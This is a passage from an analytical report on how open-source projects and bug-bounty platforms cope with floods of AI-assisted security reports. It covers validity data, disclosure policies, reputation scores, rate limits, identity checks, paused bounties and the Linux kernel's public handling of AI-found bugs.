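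Another result supports keeping analysis out of the first report. Maintainers rejected or corrected about a third of the technical claims and a third of the proposed fixes even in reports they confirmed as valid, whether or not the reporter used AI. Patches may still be worth having, as Larson argued in 2024, but maintainers have to check them as closely as they check the bug.

Among AI-involved reports with a verdict, the valid share rose by 4.89 percentage points a quarter, which agrees with what the kernel's and curl's maintainers have described. But the share without a clear verdict also grew, from 43% in 2024 to 52% in the first nine months of 2026. If maintainers settle the obvious cases and leave the unclear ones, the valid share among settled cases can rise even when the reports have not improved. Liu and colleagues found the same trend when they left out the latest quarter, so the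 newest reports alone probably didn't produce it. Maintainers may still have become more selective about which reports they settle.

Reports of bugs found by AI got the least attention. Fewer than a fifth received even one reply from a maintainer, and 62% had no clear verdict. Liu and colleagues suspect that many had no person who would answer questions. They recommend that a named human approve each report, rerun tests on request and follow the report until it is resolved.

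They followed their own advice when they sent projects 53 reports of bugs that AI had found by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs until it fails. Maintainers confirmed 37, rejected two and had not settled the rest. Maintainers had confirmed only about a quarter of the AI-found bugs in the main dataset. This comparison overstates the benefit of the advice, because fuzzing typically produces a crash that others can reproduce, and only 4% of the AI-found bugs in the dataset came from fuzzing.

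These findings apply to private reports only by analogy. The data come from public trackers and cover every kind of bug, while most serious vulnerability reports are sent privately, by people who may be hoping for a CVE or a payment. Liu and colleagues could also identify AI use only where someone had mentioned or suspected it. People who admit to using AI may be more careful than those who hide it, and counting the hidden users in the comparison group makes differences between the groups harder to see.

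### Will reporters admit to using AI?

*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. Roughly a third of projects have a formal policy that allows AI, and one in ten ban it. Most of the written policies require contributors to disclose AI use and hold them responsible for checking what they submit. Many contributors probably won't disclose it, since about one in five never mention that they used AI.

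The survey covers code contributions, and people who contribute code often hope to work with the project again and have a reputation there to protect. A stranger who sends a single security report has less to lose, so the people Django's rule is meant for may well be more likely to hide their AI use. Disclosing AI use also invites closer suspicion, and hiding it carries little risk if the report reads well. Projects can still ask about AI to help with triage, but they can't rely on the answers to keep slop out. A working proof of concept is a better requirement, because a maintainer can run it.

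### Finders who do the checking themselves

Some companies that use AI to search for vulnerabilities now also verify the findings. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects.

*開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports that a Microsoft model scanned the code and GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed by hand that the remaining problems were real and worked out how to fix them, spending about two days on each project. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99, and 14 of the fixes had reached users in a release.

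A maintainer of ImageMagick, a program for editing and converting images, told the companies that it used to take 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a report before work on a fix could start. At that rate, maintainers would spend 500 to 1,000 hours reading every thousand unchecked findings, and 50 to 100 hours reading the 99 reports, which were spread over six projects. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library, added that the bottleneck is now fixing vulnerabilities rather than finding them. Fixing them depends on the maintainers' limited time, which is presumably why the companies also supplied proposed fixes.

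The published figures do not give an accuracy rate for the pilot, because they do not show how many of the 44 unfixed reports maintainers rejected and how many are still waiting. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to present the pilot favorably, since it announced a new version of its security model at the same time. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes a second case, in which Microsoft researchers used the same system to look for bugs in the Linux kernel. Of their 59 reports, 38 led to fixes that kernel developers merged, and 33 received CVE numbers.

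An independent researcher can run a script before sending a report, but can't hire seven specialists to check it. A project that demanded this level of checking from everyone would receive reports mainly from large companies. CNCF's *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) instead asks companies to fund professional triage, proofs of concept and fixes, or to give expert employees time to help.

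### A common standard, so far unfinished

Every project has been writing its own rules, so a person who scans fifty projects has to read fifty policies. Johansson (2026), in *AI-slop and how it affects Open Source*, announced on 5 February that members of a working group at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) had begun work on a common practice that maintainers could point to. In May the group was still asking for comments, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). The group planned to collect best practices and write policy templates.

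In a guide that OpenSSF produced with the CNCF in May, Aniszczyk and colleagues tell maintainers to write down what an acceptable report must contain and to consider requiring a patch. They tell researchers to supply a proof of concept and to be open about how they used AI.

In October OpenSSF (2026) released a second guide, written by two of its other working groups, for people who search code with AI. It recommends finding possible flaws in one step and confirming them in another, because an AI agent that attempts both at once often dismisses real vulnerabilities. Reporters who ask a model to check its own findings should know that it may reject real flaws as well as report false ones. When OpenSSF (2026) summarised its new AI resources on 9 November, it listed this guide, its membership of a standards group and a survey report, but no template for dealing with slop reports.

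The working group's older advice to researchers is the opposite. OpenSSF's *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures* recommends making the report as complete as possible early on, so that the text can later serve as an advisory or a blog post, and asks for an estimated CVSS score. This made sense when a long analysis took days to write and so showed some commitment. A researcher who follows that advice today by including a score breaks the rules of both Django and Python.

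## Can platforms reduce the flood with rate limits, reputation scores or an end to payment?

Senders may never read a project's rules for reports, but platforms can stop them before a maintainer sees anything. In 2024 Larson asked platforms for CAPTCHAs and limits on new accounts. Some now have both, along with reputation scores and identity checks, and several bounty programmes have stopped paying for reports. Hardly anyone has published figures from before and after these changes. Their effects are also hard to separate, because many of the changes came within months of one another in 2026, while the AI tools used to produce the reports were improving.

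### Reputation scores and the Node.js rule

HackerOne, a company that runs reporting channels and bug bounties for other organisations, has scored its reporters for more than a decade. Senders gain or lose points depending on how the project closes each report, on the scale in HackerOne's *Reputation*:

| How the project closes the report | Points |
|---|---|
| Valid | +7 |
| Informative (useful to know, but nothing to fix urgently) | 0 |
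| Not applicable | −5 |
| Spam | −10 |

Signal is a reporter's average number of points per report. According to HackerOne's *Signal & Impact*, informative reports, duplicates and reports that the reporter closes don't affect it, and HackerOne calculates it only for people with more than three closed reports. Newcomers therefore have no Signal.

Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, adopted a minimum HackerOne Signal of 1.0 in early 2026. The project wrote in *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) that the 30-odd reports it received between 15 December and 15 January were more than its security team could handle.

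A reporter needs about half their reports to be valid to reach 1.0, since one valid report and one that the project closes as not applicable average 1. If the bad reports are spam, about 65% of the total must be valid. A careful researcher can do that, but few of the people who sent reports to curl in 2025 would have reached 1.0.

At first, newcomers could still report through HackerOne, while people with a score below 1.0 had to contact the Node.js team on Slack. Anyone with a low score could get around this by opening a new account. On 19 February, Node.js began sending newcomers to Slack too, which closed the loophole, but the project gave no reason for the change.

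NodeSource's *Understanding Node.js' New Signal Requirement for Security Reports* defends the Slack route as an entry point for new contributors. NodeSource, which sells tools for Node.js, has a point, since a short conversation can reveal whether a person understands the finding. But a beginner now has to join Slack and send a direct message to a stranger, and someone on the team has to answer it, which moves some of the triage from HackerOne to Slack.

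Node.js has not published how many reports it has received since introducing the rule. A Node.js maintainer wrote in Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026) that in August he was still getting 20 to 40 reports a week, almost all written by AI. He didn't say whether they all concerned Node.js, so his figure isn't comparable with the 30 in a month that prompted the rule.

### Do scores filter out bad reports?

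The best before-and-after figures are more than ten years old. In 2015, HackerOne's *Improving Signal Over 10,000 Bugs* reported that 14% of reports on the platform led to a fix before the company introduced reputation scores, and 20% did afterwards. That share rose to 23% when the company also capped the number of reports that people with low scores could send. The share of invalid reports fell from 53% to 39% and then to 36%.

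HackerOne had no comparison group, and it sells the service that these figures promote. The scores also worked on people who had to write their own reports and who kept their accounts long enough to care about their scores. When HackerOne later introduced minimum Signal requirements, it found that 10% of reporters produced half of the remaining invalid reports (*Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements*). Restricting a small group of repeat offenders can achieve a lot in those conditions, but less when thousands of people each send a few bad reports.

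Signal also doesn't penalise some of the reports that maintainers complain about most. If a project closes an accurate description of harmless behaviour as informative, the sender loses nothing and can send another. Senders also lose nothing by withdrawing a report. *AI Slop Is Polluting Bug Bounty Platforms with Fake Vulnerability Reports* (Gooding, 2025) describes a report to curl that cited functions that do not exist. The sender kept their reputation by closing the report before curl could reject it.

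Gooding also quotes Benjamin Piouffle, a software engineer at Open Collective, which handles money for community groups. Piouffle said AI reports might force his organisation to move to a platform such as HackerOne and accept reports only from verified researchers, which would "make it harder for junior researchers to break into the industry". That would also hurt projects, because they will need experienced researchers in a few years and those researchers have to start as juniors.

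GitHub (2026) tried to answer this objection in July, when it adopted a Signal requirement for the bounty on its own products. It wrote that newcomers could send up to four reports while they establish a record, and that this was enough for someone with a genuine finding to show their skill. HackerOne's current rules allow only three.

At PyCon US in May 2026, maintainers said they wanted a measure of a contributor's quality that would be hard to fake, and a few tried out a tool that assesses GitHub profiles. But they expected AI agents to "route around" any such measure once it was widely used, according to the Python Software Foundation.

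Signal is harder to fake than a busy-looking profile because the score rises only when a project accepts real reports. An agent that earns a high score by finding real flaws is doing what maintainers want. However, HackerOne applies one score across all its programmes. An operator could submit ten valid reports to easy targets and then send Node.js ten worthless ones before the score fell below 1.0.

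### Identity checks and automatic closing

People can get around a score more simply by opening new accounts. Bugcrowd, a HackerOne competitor, found people using several accounts to escape bans and spread out their reports. Some were apparently also using its verdicts as feedback to train AI systems. In May 2026 it began requiring proof of identity for the paid programmes it manages. It also bans accounts with ten or more invalid reports, limits how many open reports a poor performer may have, and makes every sender pass a CAPTCHA. Bugcrowd published no results when it announced these measures.

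HackerOne made identity checks compulsory for paid programmes between July and September. Over the same months it expanded the use of AI agents that close clear cases of spam, duplicates, and informative or not-applicable reports. In October it gave customers more control over who may report to their public programmes and how many reports they receive. Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, gives the company's account of what followed:

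- HackerOne received more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than in any earlier quarter, 130% more than a year before and 22% more than in the second quarter.
- In October, volume was slightly below its September peak.
- The platform processed about 2.4 times as many reports in October as a year earlier.
- Agents now handle close to half of all reports, and HackerOne rates them at least as accurate as its human analysts on these simpler cases.

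Lee is HackerOne's vice-president of operations, and customers pay the company to filter reports, so it has an interest in showing that the filters work. He writes that the ratio of good reports to bad is improving but gives no figures. The volume figures show that reports kept increasing in the quarter when HackerOne introduced the identity check, so the check did not reverse the growth, though growth might have been faster without it. The company's capacity to deal with the reports did improve.

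Automatic closing can save maintainers a lot of reading, but it carries the same risk as Larson's "near zero" reply, on a much larger scale. HackerOne has a similar safeguard in which a person reviews a closed report if the sender comments on it, but a beginner may assume that the verdict is final and give up.

The identity check also excludes some people. Reporters must be at least 18 and hold a physical document that HackerOne's verification partner supports. The company makes no exceptions for unsupported documents, according to its *ID Verification*, but it invites minors to ask about alternatives. Unpaid programmes are exempt, which lets newcomers build a record there but also means the check does little for open-source projects that never paid for reports.

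### Limits on the number of reports

HackerOne and GitHub now both limit how many private reports a person can send, but in different ways. Under HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*, people who do not meet a programme's Signal requirement get three trial reports, shared across all such programmes. One valid report on any programme restores all three, while someone who uses them up without success must wait 90 days. Some programmes accept no trial reports, according to HackerOne's *Restricted from Submissions*.

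This limit separates careful reporters from careless ones fairly well. If each report has an independent 50% chance of being valid, a newcomer has a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row. With a 5% chance, the figure is about 86%. Duplicates make the rule harsher. A trial report that duplicates a valid, still-secret report restores only one trial, and one that duplicates a published flaw restores none. A trial report that a project closes as informative also restores none, so an honest beginner who finds three ordinary bugs has to wait.

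GitHub's limits apply whatever the sender's record, unless a maintainer exempts them. They are set out in GitHub's *Privately reporting a security vulnerability*:

- One person may send 25 private reports in 24 hours across all repositories, which are the places where projects keep their code.
- One person may send five to any single repository in that time.
- A repository accepts ten in total from all senders, unless its maintainers choose another number.

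These limits are recent. An earlier version of GitHub's *Privately reporting a security vulnerability* listed none, and in a discussion with maintainers earlier in 2026 GitHub was still only "looking at" rate limiting. It had good reason to act, since private reports across the site rose from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 a week for most of May, according to GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026).

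The default limits protect a project from a sudden burst of reports but do little about a steady stream. Python's 175 reports in the first half of 2026 came to only about one a day, and a repository that accepts ten a day could receive 300 a month. Maintainers can lower the daily limit, but it would then turn away later reports, good or bad. A spammer could also use the limit to block others. Two accounts that each sent five reports would fill the default allowance, and a stranger who had found a real flaw would have to wait until the 24 hours were over to report it.

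Maintainers can reduce that risk by exempting reporters they already know and trust. They can also customise the reporting form, for instance to require a proof of concept of at least 100 characters. The default form also asks for a proof of concept, but GitHub's *Configuring private vulnerability reporting for a repository* notes that the site does not enforce this on reports that software submits directly, so an agent can skip it. A customised form applies to those reports too.

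The limits on private reports do not cover public issues or pull requests. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes separate controls that let maintainers restrict pull requests to established collaborators or turn them off, but these do not affect private reports. GitHub has not published figures on how the number or quality of private reports changed after it introduced the limits.

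### Ending payment

Money can encourage people to send reports they haven't checked, because an accepted report may earn thousands of dollars and the sender loses little if it is rejected. Harry Sintonen, the security researcher who exposed the bogus curl report, told Gooding that some organisations had paid the same sender because it was cheaper than hiring an expert to judge the claim.

The Internet Bug Bounty paid people for finding flaws in widely used open-source software, using a shared fund supported by software companies. It had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, 80% for finding flaws and 20% for helping to fix them, according to Slashdot's summary, *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. In 2026 it stopped accepting submissions. HackerOne, through which it ran, said that AI was finding flaws faster and that the balance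 between discovery and the capacity to fix them had shifted. This reason would apply even if every report were valid, because paying people to find more flaws lengthens the backlog when maintainers already have more real ones than they can fix.

Node.js had paid its reporters from this fund since 2016 and has no budget of its own for rewards. The project announced in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* that it would still accept reports through HackerOne but no longer pay for them. It ended payment because it lost the funding, not to deter slop. Because the Signal rule was already in place, it would also be hard to tell which change caused any later fall in reports.

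Google's Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program covers the company's own open-source projects, including the Go language, with rewards from $100 to $31,337. It has accepted no new reports of vulnerabilities in those projects since 1 October 2026. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google's explanation: "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid".

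This seems to conflict with the better reports that the Linux kernel and curl were receiving by then, but Google was describing only automated submissions, and it published no counts. Its definition of a valid report may also be narrower. The programme covers flaws that substantially affect the confidentiality or integrity of users' data, so a report of a real but ordinary bug would not qualify, though Tarreau could call it correct. High rewards also attract people who run a tool and submit everything it produces. Lee had observed in May that public programmes covering open-source code were getting especially many reports, with more duplicates, because several people scanned the same code.

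Despite the suspension, Google still accepts reports about its software supply chain, such as flaws in how it configures its repositories, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). Google also directs researchers to a separate programme that pays for security improvements to its open-source code. This moves money from finding flaws towards fixing them, the change HackerOne said the Internet Bug Bounty needed. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

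GitHub still pays for reports, but it now pays its regular researchers more than the public. Since 27 July it has offered the public $250 for a low-severity flaw and $10,000 for a critical one. Members of an invitation-only programme get $1,000 for a low-severity flaw and at least $30,000 for a critical one. Researchers can qualify with one critical finding or seven low-severity ones, so a talented newcomer can move up quickly, though their first finding pays less.

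The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison for ending payment comes from curl. After the project stopped paying for reports, their quality rose but their volume doubled. Better AI models could account for much of the rise in quality. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, paused its bounty in April because of low-quality reports, but gives no figures for what happened next.

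Such counts also do not measure whether ending payment drives away genuine researchers. Sintonen feared that they would give up if slop took the rewards, but they may give up just as readily if there are no rewards. A skilled person who spends weeks looking for a deep flaw has more reason to want payment than someone who runs a scanner overnight.

### Handling reports in public

Linus Torvalds proposed ending the secrecy around AI-found bugs instead. In his May 2026 announcement of a test version of Linux, he wrote that people on the kernel's private security list spent all their time forwarding reports or explaining that someone had already fixed the bug. He argued that bugs found with AI are "pretty much by definition not secret" (reproduced in GamingOnLinux, *Linux head says AI tools are great but they're making the security*, 2026). Private handling makes duplication worse because reporters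 cannot check whether someone has already reported the same bug, as they could on a public list.

The kernel's new documentation puts this into practice by having reporters treat AI-assisted findings as public, since these often reach the team from several researchers on the same day, as Willy Tarreau, who wrote it, observed in a quote in Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*. Reporters should mention that they have a reproducer but share it only in private. The private list remains available for urgent bugs. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, public discussion also tends to produce better fixes, because a small closed group can overlook legitimate uses of the code and has limited means of testing.

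The traditional argument for keeping reports private is that maintainers need to work on a fix "without alerting bad actors", as GitHub's *What to do when you receive a vulnerability report* puts it. Torvalds would presumably reply that an attacker can run the same tools. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Klyver, 2026) quotes a message from Tim Shephard, who had reported several flaws in the cloud software OpenStack. He asked whether maintainers could harden their systems faster than attackers could rediscover old weaknesses, and argued for shorter periods of exposure.

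Attackers who could find a flaw may not have found it yet, and a public report shows them where to look while every user is still running the vulnerable version. Many users then take weeks to install a fix. Keeping the reproducer private helps only a little, because an attacker with a clear description could ask an AI model to write a new one. Tarreau himself noted in the Linux kernel mailing list's *Documentation* thread that AI tools are good at writing reproducers.

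Torvalds' argument is strongest for bugs that several people have already reported, where secrecy protects little and duplicates take up the team's time. It is weaker for a flaw reported only once, perhaps after a long and expensive search with a very capable model. The kernel's rule treats both kinds of bug as public if the reporter used AI, although the number of independent reports would be better evidence of how easy a flaw is to find. The rule also gives reporters who want to keep a finding private a reason to hide their use of AI. The kernel's developers have not published duplicate counts from before and after the change, which would help measure its effect on their workload.
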